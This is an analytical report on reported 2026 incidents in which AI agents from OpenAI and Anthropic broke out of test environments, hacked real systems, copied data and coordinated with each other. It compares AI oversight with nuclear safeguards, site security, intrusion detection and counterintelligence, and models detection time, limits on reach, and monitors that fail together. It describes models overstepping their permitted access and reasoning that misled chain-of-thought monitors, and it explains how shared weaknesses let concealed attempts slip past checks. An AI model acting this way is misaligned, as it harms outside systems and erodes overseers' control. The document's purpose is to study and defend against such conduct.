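After the attack, other developers searched their own records. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed within weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic has published a detailed assessment of four such incidents. In each one, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real systems.

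| Incident | Reach | How people noticed | Detection time | Response time | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems and, after the escape, the internet | Security alert about OpenAI's own systems | 10 days from the first outside break-in | At least 5.5 hours | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers, private code and data copied, 956 OpenAI secrets read |
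| Claude Mythos 5 | Open internet | Search of old transcripts, July 2026 | Not until the run was over | Nobody intervened | 15 outside systems installed a harmful package, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open internet | Same search | Not until the runs were over | Nobody intervened | User data copied in bulk from a real company, and records deleted |
| Internal Anthropic model | Open internet | Same search | Not until the run was over | The model stopped by itself | Break-ins to outside accounts |
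| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Open internet | Found in August 2026 while staff gathered transcripts for METR | About 7 months | Nobody intervened | Break-ins to outside systems |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic discovered the incidents only by going through stored transcripts, so its response time made no difference to the harm. The internal model stopped after identifying its targets as real, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

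These four incidents are not independent evidence of how often models misbehave, because the same outside company built all the exercises. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better isolation would have kept the models off the internet in every case, whatever they were inclined to do.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence, but the models' written reasoning still misled people. On 30 July, Anthropic first said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible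 harm more often but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tested several safeguards on the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but its new monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A model that deceives itself, or reasons carelessly towards the conclusion that suits its task, can get past this kind of check without planning to conceal anything. Monitors that judge actions separately from the model's explanation are less vulnerable to this.

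Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated, so their clean results were not evidence of how the model would behave in that situation. When Anthropic later recreated it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

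Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate all four cases independently. UK AISI has reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

### Counting only the cases that somebody found

In all these incidents the agents left a lot of evidence. OpenAI's agents wrote tens of thousands of messages that staff could later read, and their reasoning was often explicit about cheating. Anthropic could follow each step of its models' attacks. The evidence was in the records for days or months, and the main obstacle was that nobody had looked at it or that those who had did not see its importance. More monitoring and a quicker response should help considerably with models like these.

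But an agent that left no noticeable evidence wouldn't appear in any of these records. The incidents show that some agents are easy to catch once people look, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all misbehaviour is easy to catch. The number of known cases has also grown as people have searched more. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, but this search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth.

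Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search. However, finding all four known cases is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a catch rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which might accept the same poor excuses that the offline monitor had accepted.

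The searches also don't give a meaningful rate of misbehaviour. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 transcripts in the first search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts in the second. The rates differ almost 3,000-fold because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to attack anything. A developer would have to count the model's opportunities to misbehave in order to estimate how often it takes them.

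Outsiders have found cases too. On 4 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI published its technical report, researchers announced that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been posting on a public German wiki. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. More discoveries followed within days (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These agents were conspicuous because anyone could read the wiki, so even a large overlap between the results of such searches would be little evidence about better-hidden cases.

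The public also learns only of cases that a developer or an outsider chooses to disclose. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without announcing it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour, particularly when it falls short of an ordinary security breach. OpenAI has promised a framework for such disclosures. Until developers follow a common rule, one company may have more published incidents than another only because it searches harder or discloses more.

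This selection affects the detection times as well as the number of cases. Incidents that nobody has found have no detection time, so any average leaves them out and looks shorter than it should. The January case would have been missing from a list drawn up in July, and adding it in August raised the longest known detection time to about seven months. On the other hand, the published cases probably include too many slow failures, because a developer has little reason to report an agent that a monitor stopped within minutes, before it did any harm. The times in the table therefore describe these incidents reliably, but a developer shouldn't treat them as typical of its own safeguards. It can measure the speed of its safeguards more directly by staging harmless violations at times its staff don't expect and recording how long they take to notice and stop each one.

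## How other fields deal with adversaries they cannot rule out

AI developers have only a short record of incidents to learn from. Nuclear inspectors, site guards, network security teams and counterintelligence officers have dealt with possible concealment for decades, and none expects to prove that nobody is hiding anything. They estimate how fast an adversary could do serious harm and try to detect and respond to it sooner, though all four fields have had long-lasting failures.

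### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to make bombs. When it plans inspections, it assumes that a government diverting material would try to hide the diversion, according to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary.

A significant quantity is roughly the smallest amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion, and it determines how often inspectors visit. In the table, highly enriched uranium means uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need.

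| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

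A bomb also needs explosives, electronics and secret workshops. The IAEA cannot rule out that a government already has the means to convert the material, so it assumes in its standard inspection criteria that the government does (IAEA glossary, 2022 edition). In setting conversion times, it also assumes that the other components are ready and tested. Inspectors therefore time their visits to the fastest route, because a well-prepared government could finish between visits timed to a slower one.

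For the most dangerous materials, the goals don't quite meet this standard. A government that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. It would still have to assemble the bomb, a step that conversion time doesn't include. Where conditions allow, the IAEA can inspect at random with little notice, which makes it harder for a government to choose a safe day to take material.

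Nuclear inspectors call their catch rate the "detection probability". The IAEA chooses it in advance, using 90% as its "high" level and 20% as its "low" one, and then works out how many items to check. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, so a government would have to empty five of them to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors must open 37 canisters at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those five, but only five canisters for a 20% chance. A government that emptied a single canister would have a 63% chance of escaping detection even if inspectors opened 37.

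The IAEA also expects the risk of early discovery to deter governments, so a 20% chance of detection may be more useful than it sounds. But the agency acknowledges in its 2022 glossary that the strength of this deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

Iran concealed much of its nuclear work while under IAEA safeguards, which had applied there since 1974. In 2003 it acknowledged that it had spent 18 years developing centrifuges to enrich uranium and 12 years working on enrichment with lasers. An exiled opposition group had drawn attention to the enrichment site at Natanz the year before. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran's accounts kept changing, and it admitted some experiments only after laboratory analysis had contradicted its denials.

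The centrifuge tests used only 1.9 kg of uranium gas, whereas a significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes. Inspections designed to detect a bomb's worth of material missing from declared sites were poorly suited to detecting people learning to enrich uranium somewhere else. The IAEA wrote in 2003 that it had no evidence so far of a link to a weapons programme. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003.

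After discovering undeclared nuclear material and sites in some countries in the early 1990s, the IAEA started checking whether governments' declarations were complete as well as correct. Since 1997 it has offered governments an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) therefore offers no credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material.

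Even knowledge of declared material goes out of date. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, about ten significant quantities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that verification was overdue under the one-month goal by the end of July. Nearly a year after the attacks, the agency could not give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. The IAEA calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", according to Al-Monitor (2026). In November 2026, 17 months after the bombing began, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report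 says* (2026).

The IAEA did not treat this lack of evidence as a clean result. In January 2026 it told Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted any material. Its 2001 glossary also lists blocking an inspector as a possible anomaly in itself. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for any period in which its monitors were switched off or its records were incomplete.

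The international response has been slow even when inspectors have found something. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board made the referral in September 2026 because Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The board said Iran had been failing to cooperate since 2019.

### Physical protection of sites

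Guards at a nuclear store or a bank vault have only minutes to stop an intruder. Engineers design the defences around a rule called timely detection. When the alarm sounds, the rest of the intruder's task must take longer than the guards need to arrive.

Suppose an intruder needs 12 minutes to get through the fence, reach the vault and open it, and the guards need 5 minutes to arrive.

| Alarm | Time the intruder still needs | Guards arrive | Result |
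|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | 9 minutes | Minute 8 | 4 minutes to spare |
| Minute 9 | 3 minutes | Minute 14 | 2 minutes too late |

The guards can prevent the theft only if the alarm sounds before minute 7. A later alarm may still help the police chase the thief.

This makes the timing of a sensor as important as its catch rate. Suppose the intruder passes sensors at minutes 3, 6 and 9, which work independently and catch 60%, 50% and 99% of intruders. Only the first two can bring the guards in time, so the chance of a timely alarm is

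$$1 - (0.4 \times 0.5) = 80\%.$$

The best sensor adds nothing because its alarm comes too late for the guards to arrive in time. If they could arrive in two and a half minutes, that sensor would count too, and the chance would rise to 99.8%. If instead somebody spent two minutes checking each alarm on camera before calling the guards, the alarm from the sensor at minute 6 would also come too late, and the chance would fall to 60%.

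The position of a barrier matters for the same reason. An extra wall next to the vault gives the guards more time after the alarm, while one outside the first sensor only delays the intruder before anyone has been alerted.

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Sensors detected them, but the guards reacted slowly because the site had so many false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the breach was broken. Better sensors would probably have made little difference. Similarly, an earlier alert might not have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when staff saw a warning and let the tests continue.

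A developer can also use the rule to work out how quickly it must detect an attack. If an attack takes 13 hours to spread, roughly as long as the one at Hugging Face, and staff need five and a half hours to begin stopping it, the alert has to come within the first seven and a half hours.

### Computer intrusions

Network security teams commonly assume that someone will get in, an approach known as "assume breach". They call the time an intruder goes undetected "dwell time". The *M-Trends 2026 Report* from Mandiant, Google's security firm, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. Fixed Intel gives earlier medians of 146 days for 2015 and 10 for 2023. Detection therefore became much faster between 2015 and 2023, then slowed slightly over the next two years.

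| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Time before detection |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days (median) |
| The organisation found the intruder itself | 9 days (median) |
| An outsider told the organisation | 25 days (median) |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | 393 days (average) |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, thinks the recent rise in the median is probably due to intruders getting better at evading defences. Espionage groups also rose from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, so the median might have risen even if no kind of intruder had become harder to find.

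For a developer worried about concealment, the 122-day figure is more relevant than the headline figure of 14 days, because spies try to stay hidden, while many criminals want the victim to know about the intrusion. In 44% of ransomware cases, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Such cases can make detection look better than it is. If ten spies each stay hidden for 100 days, the median is 100 days. Adding eleven extortionists who announce themselves after five days lowers the median to five, even though the spies still stay hidden for 100 days.

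Organisations discovered 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders reported 34%, and attackers announced the other 14%. Outsiders tend to report intrusions that a company's own monitoring has missed, which are probably harder to find, so the gap between 9 and 25 days doesn't mean that internal monitoring saves 16 days in any given case. OpenAI's own alert came about ten days after its agents' first outside break-in, which is close to the median for internal discoveries. All these figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found.

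The evidence needed to measure the damage can disappear during a long dwell time. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so a company that discovers an intruder after 393 days has lost the records of roughly the first 300. Some intruders also wipe logs. Mandiant warns that without those records, a company may have to assume the worst about what the intruder took. Copying logs immediately to a separate system protects them even if the intruder controls the original machine.

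Attackers have also become faster. One criminal group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the serious damage. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A team that took an hour to deal with a minor alert could once expect to finish before the second group got in, but now it usually can't. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent. The timely-detection rule applies here too, but the delay is now so short that people may be unable to respond in time unless the network slows the intruder down.

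### Trusted insiders

An insider has authorised access, so there may be no break-in to detect. The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's figures, for example, get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the companies give them accounts and equipment. The same problem appears in a larger sample of fraud by employees, which typically lasts 12 months before it is detected.

Some spies have operated for many years before being caught. Aldrich Ames of the CIA sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994, and passed two lie-detector tests in that time. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years while working as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 to 2001. These cases are famous partly because they went on so long, so they show how long concealment can last, not how long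 it usually lasts. Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, was arrested the year after he offered submarine secrets to a foreign government in 2020. That government had passed his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as buyers.

Intelligence agencies try to limit the damage a traitor can do by giving each employee only the secrets that the job requires. Hanssen could search the FBI's case files well beyond his own work, and even looked for signs that the bureau was investigating him. Restricting access more tightly seems to have helped the CIA. After Ames betrayed much of its network of Soviet agents in 1985, the agency sharply reduced the number of people who knew about new recruits early the next year. Those recruits generally survived, although Ames was free until 1994. But he was posted to Rome in 1986, so the new rules may not be the only reason. The restrictions did not reveal who the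 traitor was, and the search may have lost urgency once the losses stopped.

Separation of duties means that no one person can both carry out a transaction and check it. Barings, a British bank, lacked this separation in Singapore, where Nick Leeson ran both trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. This let him hide his losses. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended taking the second job away from him, but managers did not do so. His hidden losses grew from about £208 million at the end of that year to £827 million when the bank failed in February 1995. An independent settlement office would very probably have noticed the missing money earlier, even without suspecting Leeson of dishonesty.

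Cases like these are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Nobody can know whether Barings would have survived with a second person in the settlement office, or what Hanssen would have stolen with narrower access. The betrayals that such rules prevented are also hard to count, because people who see no opportunity may never try.

### Where AI agents differ from human adversaries

A developer can pause an agent in the middle of a task, which a guard can't do to a burglar. If the system holds every large payment until someone approves it, the reviewer can take as long as they need. In the vault example, this would be like freezing the intruder at minute 6 until the guards arrived. Holding every action would remove most of the benefit of a fast agent, so holds make most sense for rare actions that would be hard to undo.

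Developers can also record everything an agent reads, writes and does, while investigators of a human spy have to reconstruct years of conversations and copied papers. Developers can rerun a copy of the agent from the same point, as Anthropic did after its incidents. This lets them estimate how often the agent would take the same action, which an employer can't do for a bookkeeper. But the copy may behave differently if it recognises the rerun as a test, and records help only if the agent can't alter them.

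A developer can inspect its own models without anyone's permission, so it doesn't face the obstacle that has kept the IAEA out of Iran's bombed sites. Outside reviewers do face it, because they depend on the company for transcripts, access and time, much as inspectors depend on a government. The IAEA's practice of withholding a conclusion when it can't inspect may be the most useful part of the comparison for them.

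Several differences favour the agent. The IAEA can base its inspection schedule on physics and chemistry, and its table of conversion times was the same in 2022 as in 2001. Nobody has a comparable table for AI. How long an agent would need to do serious damage depends on its abilities, its access and the number of copies running, and all three can change with a new model or new permissions. A developer could estimate these times by having red teams try to cause such damage in a closed environment, but it would have to repeat this for each model.

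Large numbers of agents also weaken rules designed for people. Requiring a second signature helps prevent theft because most employees are honest and a thief takes a risk by asking a colleague to join in. Copies of one model may share aims, so a second copy's approval may add little. An agent looking for accomplices may also find them easily. Although some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, most of those in contact with one another took part, so a developer can't count on enough copies refusing.

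Counter-intelligence has often relied on someone betraying the spy. The FBI identified Hanssen from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, and the country to which Toebbe tried to sell secrets turned him in. An AI agent acting on its own has nobody paying it who could give it away, and no unexplained wealth for a colleague to notice. Developers would have to find the evidence in its records and in the effects of its actions.

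It is also uncertain whether deterrence would work on an AI. A 20% chance of discovery might deter a government that fears sanctions or war, but it might have no effect on an AI agent that doesn't mind being shut down or cares only about finishing its current task. So it seems unsafe to copy another field's detection probability without asking how much of that field's success came from fear of being caught.

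In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked for better precedents in industries whose accidents resemble AI failures in speed, scale and irreversibility, concentrating on those that handle biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They recommend tiered access to a company's internal models, safety checks before staff start using them, and emergency plans agreed with governments. These rules suit something that can spread quickly, but a virus doesn't plan around a laboratory's procedures. An AI agent might both spread and plan, so developers probably need containment rules from biology as well as the suspicion of insiders used in counterintelligence.

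The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead borrows the warning systems that intelligence agencies use for military threats. It lists seven signs to watch for, such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and defines a scale from level 0, with no signs anywhere, to level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. A shared scale could help companies and governments agree in advance when to act. But the levels depend on observed signs, so a model that hid its behaviour well would keep the reading low. To avoid false reassurance, the scale would need an "unknown" entry for when monitoring has lapsed or nobody has tested whether it could catch the behaviour.

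## Calculating the value of less reach, fewer opportunities and faster detection

Site guards and nuclear inspectors plan their defences around how quickly an adversary could do serious harm. A developer can do the same for an AI agent with a simple model that multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{opportunities} \times \text{chance of an attempt} \times \text{harm per attempt}.$$

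For example, an agent with 2,000 opportunities a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an attempt at each would make two attempts a year on average. The harm from an attempt grows until somebody stops the agent, or until the agent has done all the harm its reach allows:

$$\text{harm per attempt} = \min\big(\text{harm rate} \times (\text{detection time} + \text{response time}),\ \text{cap}\big).$$

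The model and the numbers in its worked examples are illustrative. A unit of harm could stand for $1,000 stolen or one customer record copied.

### Which safeguard to improve first

Suppose a misbehaving agent does 10 units of harm an hour and its reach caps the total at 1,000. One developer takes five days to notice. Another has the fast monitor from the earlier example, which took 15 minutes, and the slow response, which took two and a half hours.

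| | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 120 hours | 0.25 hours |
| Response time | 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Harm per attempt | 1,000 (the cap) | 27.5 |
| Saved by halving detection time | 370 | 1.25 |
| Saved by halving response time | 0 | 12.5 |
| Saved by halving the cap | 500 | 0 |

When detection is slow, the agent reaches the cap after 100 hours, so responding faster saves nothing and lowering the cap saves the most. When detection is fast, halving the response time saves ten times as much as halving the detection time.

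A lower cap looks worthless in the last column only because the monitor there catches every attempt. If it misses one attempt in ten, and those attempts run to the cap, the average harm is

$$0.9 \times 27.5 + 0.1 \times 1{,}000 \approx 125.$$

The tenth of attempts that are missed accounts for 100 of the 125 units. Halving the cap would save 50 units per attempt, compared with about 11 from halving the response time. A developer that measures detection time only on the attempts it caught would record 15 minutes and might spend its money on the wrong safeguard.

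A trading accident in 2012 shows how much harm can build up in minutes when nothing caps it. On 1 August, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm eventually lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or about $10 million a minute. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them.

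Knight Capital had also not linked the account involved to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. If the loss built up evenly, a control that halted trading once it reached $50 million would have taken effect after about five minutes, whether or not anyone read the emails. The loss probably built up less evenly, since the firm also had to get rid of several billion dollars of shares it had never meant to hold.

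Fraud data give some support to the assumption that harm grows with time. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* summarizes the ACFE's 2026 survey of workplace fraud. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million, 28 times as much, for those that lasted more than five years. A constant rate of theft would produce about this ratio if typical frauds in the two groups lasted three months and seven years. But executives steal more and go undetected for longer, so part of the difference comes from who committed the fraud, and catching a given fraud earlier might save less than the ratio suggests.

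### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harm comes all at once. An agent trying to copy a secret database may spend hours looking for the password without doing any damage, then copy everything in a minute. In such cases, detection helps only if someone stops the agent before it copies the data.

Suppose the agent needs $T$ hours to reach the decisive step and staff need $R$ hours to respond, so the alert must come within $T-R$ hours. If the monitor is equally likely to flag the attempt at any moment and takes $\mu$ hours on average, the share of attempts that succeed is

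$$e^{-(T-R)/\mu}.$$

The table gives this share for a response time of 2.5 hours.

| Time to the decisive step | Detection takes 5 hours on average | Detection takes 1 hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 22% | 0.06% |
| 5 hours | 61% | 8% |
| 2.5 hours or less | 100% | 100% |

When the agent needs 10 hours, detecting it five times as fast cuts its success rate about 400-fold. In the earlier model, where harm builds up steadily, the same improvement could cut the loss at most fivefold. But the benefit is fragile, because a new model that works twice as fast would raise the success rate from 0.06% to 8%, or about 150-fold, with the same monitor and staff.

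In the bottom row, detection makes no difference. Security Magazine describes an AI-assisted attack in which intruders moved through a company's cloud systems and copied a database in less than an hour. A team that needed two and a half hours to respond would have lost the data even if its alarm had sounded at the start.

Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that an agent can delete a company's live database or publish a password with a single tool call. To prevent this, the developer has to check the action before it runs or withhold the permission. The developer can also make some harm reversible, though not the publication of a secret. If the agent deletes the database but can't reach the backup, the company loses a day's work instead of the whole business.

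The formula also assumes that the monitor flags every attempt eventually. If the agent can hide 10% of its attempts completely, at least 10% succeed no matter how quickly the monitor catches the rest.

### Independent checks and shared failure

Developers try to reduce missed attempts by adding more checks. If three checks each miss 10% of attempts, and their misses are independent, all three miss only

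$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a shared failure that defeats all three at once. The share of attempts that get past every check becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 2.1\%,$$

which is 21 times as high. The shared failure sets a floor that more checks of the same kind can't lower.

| Safeguards | Attempts that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three checks, no shared failure | 0.1% |
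| Three checks, 2% chance of shared failure | 2.1% |
| Ten checks, 2% chance of shared failure | 2.0% |
| Three better checks that each miss 5%, 2% chance of shared failure | 2.0% |
| Three checks, 1% chance of shared failure | 1.1% |
| Three checks with a 2% chance of shared failure, plus a poor check that misses half of all attempts but fails separately | 1.0% |

The poor check in the last row does more good than seven extra checks that share the old weakness.

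Concealment affects the calculation through this floor. Three AI reviewers that read the same transcript will all be misled, however carefully they read, if the agent has altered it or has learned to write reasoning that looks innocent to all of them. When every check misses an attempt, no alert comes, so detection and response times don't matter and the attempt does the full 1,000 units of harm. A 2.1% chance of this adds about 21 units to the expected harm of every attempt. If the developer lowers the cap to 100 units, the added harm falls to about 2 units. Reducing reach is the only safeguard in the model that lowers the harm when concealed misbehaviour succeeds, though it doesn't make success less likely.

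### How often independent work fails together

Engineers of redundant hardware have long allowed for shared failures. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the international standard IEC 61508 sets the assumed share of failures with a common cause at 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. Software engineers once hoped to do at least as well by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. They expected teams that never spoke to each other to make unrelated mistakes.

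Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of this idea, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to count as finished, and then ran on a million more.

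Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the same one of these cases. One of the affected programs failed 37 tests as a result, and another failed all of those tests too. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a first analysis affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. The two researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes odd, individual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions.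 If so, a developer who tests its safeguards thoroughly may be left mainly with the weaknesses those safeguards share.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complains that some supporters of the method had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether failures are independent.

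*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also tested whether voting helps. Two or more of the 48 AI-written programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, a mistake that appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several different agents.

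Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that the trios that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, almost the maximum. Voting therefore seems to have removed nearly all the individual mistakes and left one block of shared mistakes as a floor.

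Results on a wider range of problems are similar. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three AI-written programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When a single model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure was below 30%.

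### Whether AI safety checks fail together

Yang tested checks that decide whether an agent's next action may go ahead. Some were AI judges, which are language models that read the proposed action, and one was a fixed set of rules with no AI. The test included 560 dangerous actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
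|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but in the pair of judges, each missed half of what the other missed. That is far above the hardware range's upper end of 10%, although the comparison is rough. Some dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and Yang estimates that this difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the connection between judges, depending on the measure.

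A check's score on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. One extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the AI judges together already caught every dangerous action that those rules newly caught. A crude list of 50 rules missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

Nobody in this test was trying to get past the checks, which limits how far the good result for rules generalises. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of actions from fields they were not written for. A capable agent that knew the rules would probably get even more past them, so a developer can't assume that a rule layer and a judge will remain independent against such an agent.

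Buying the second judge from another company seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

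If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they both accept the same false claim in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. The measured benefit was even smaller than in this example, with same-family pairs jointly accepting 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. In these tests, a more accurate second model would usually have helped more than a more different one. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides about as much independent information as two votes.

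Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as capability rises. Each new judge might therefore miss less on its own, while the lowest miss rate a pair of judges can reach falls more slowly or not at all.

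Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven methods for training well-behaved models. They checked each method against seven conditions that could make it fail, such as the model learning early on to fake good behaviour. Three methods that fit easily into today's training share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven rely on the model safely applying what it learned in training to new situations. Dung and Mai call their assessment exploratory, and it is based on reasoning, not experiments. They left out monitoring and similar controls, but consider them promising additions because they work so differently from training.

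After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said one lesson was that security controls must be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. The experiments suggest that a developer should check for independence by measuring how often its safeguards miss the same cases, because using separate teams or suppliers does not guarantee it.

### When the model chooses its moment

So far we have treated the chance of an attempt as fixed. But a model that anticipates the safeguards might change that chance by giving up or by waiting for a better opportunity. This requires only that its behaviour adapts to what the safeguards reward, not that it has human-like wishes.

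*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a game-theoretic example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, then uses it 10,000 times if it passes them all. A misaligned assistant that inserts a security flaw in 1% of its work, whatever the situation, has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing.

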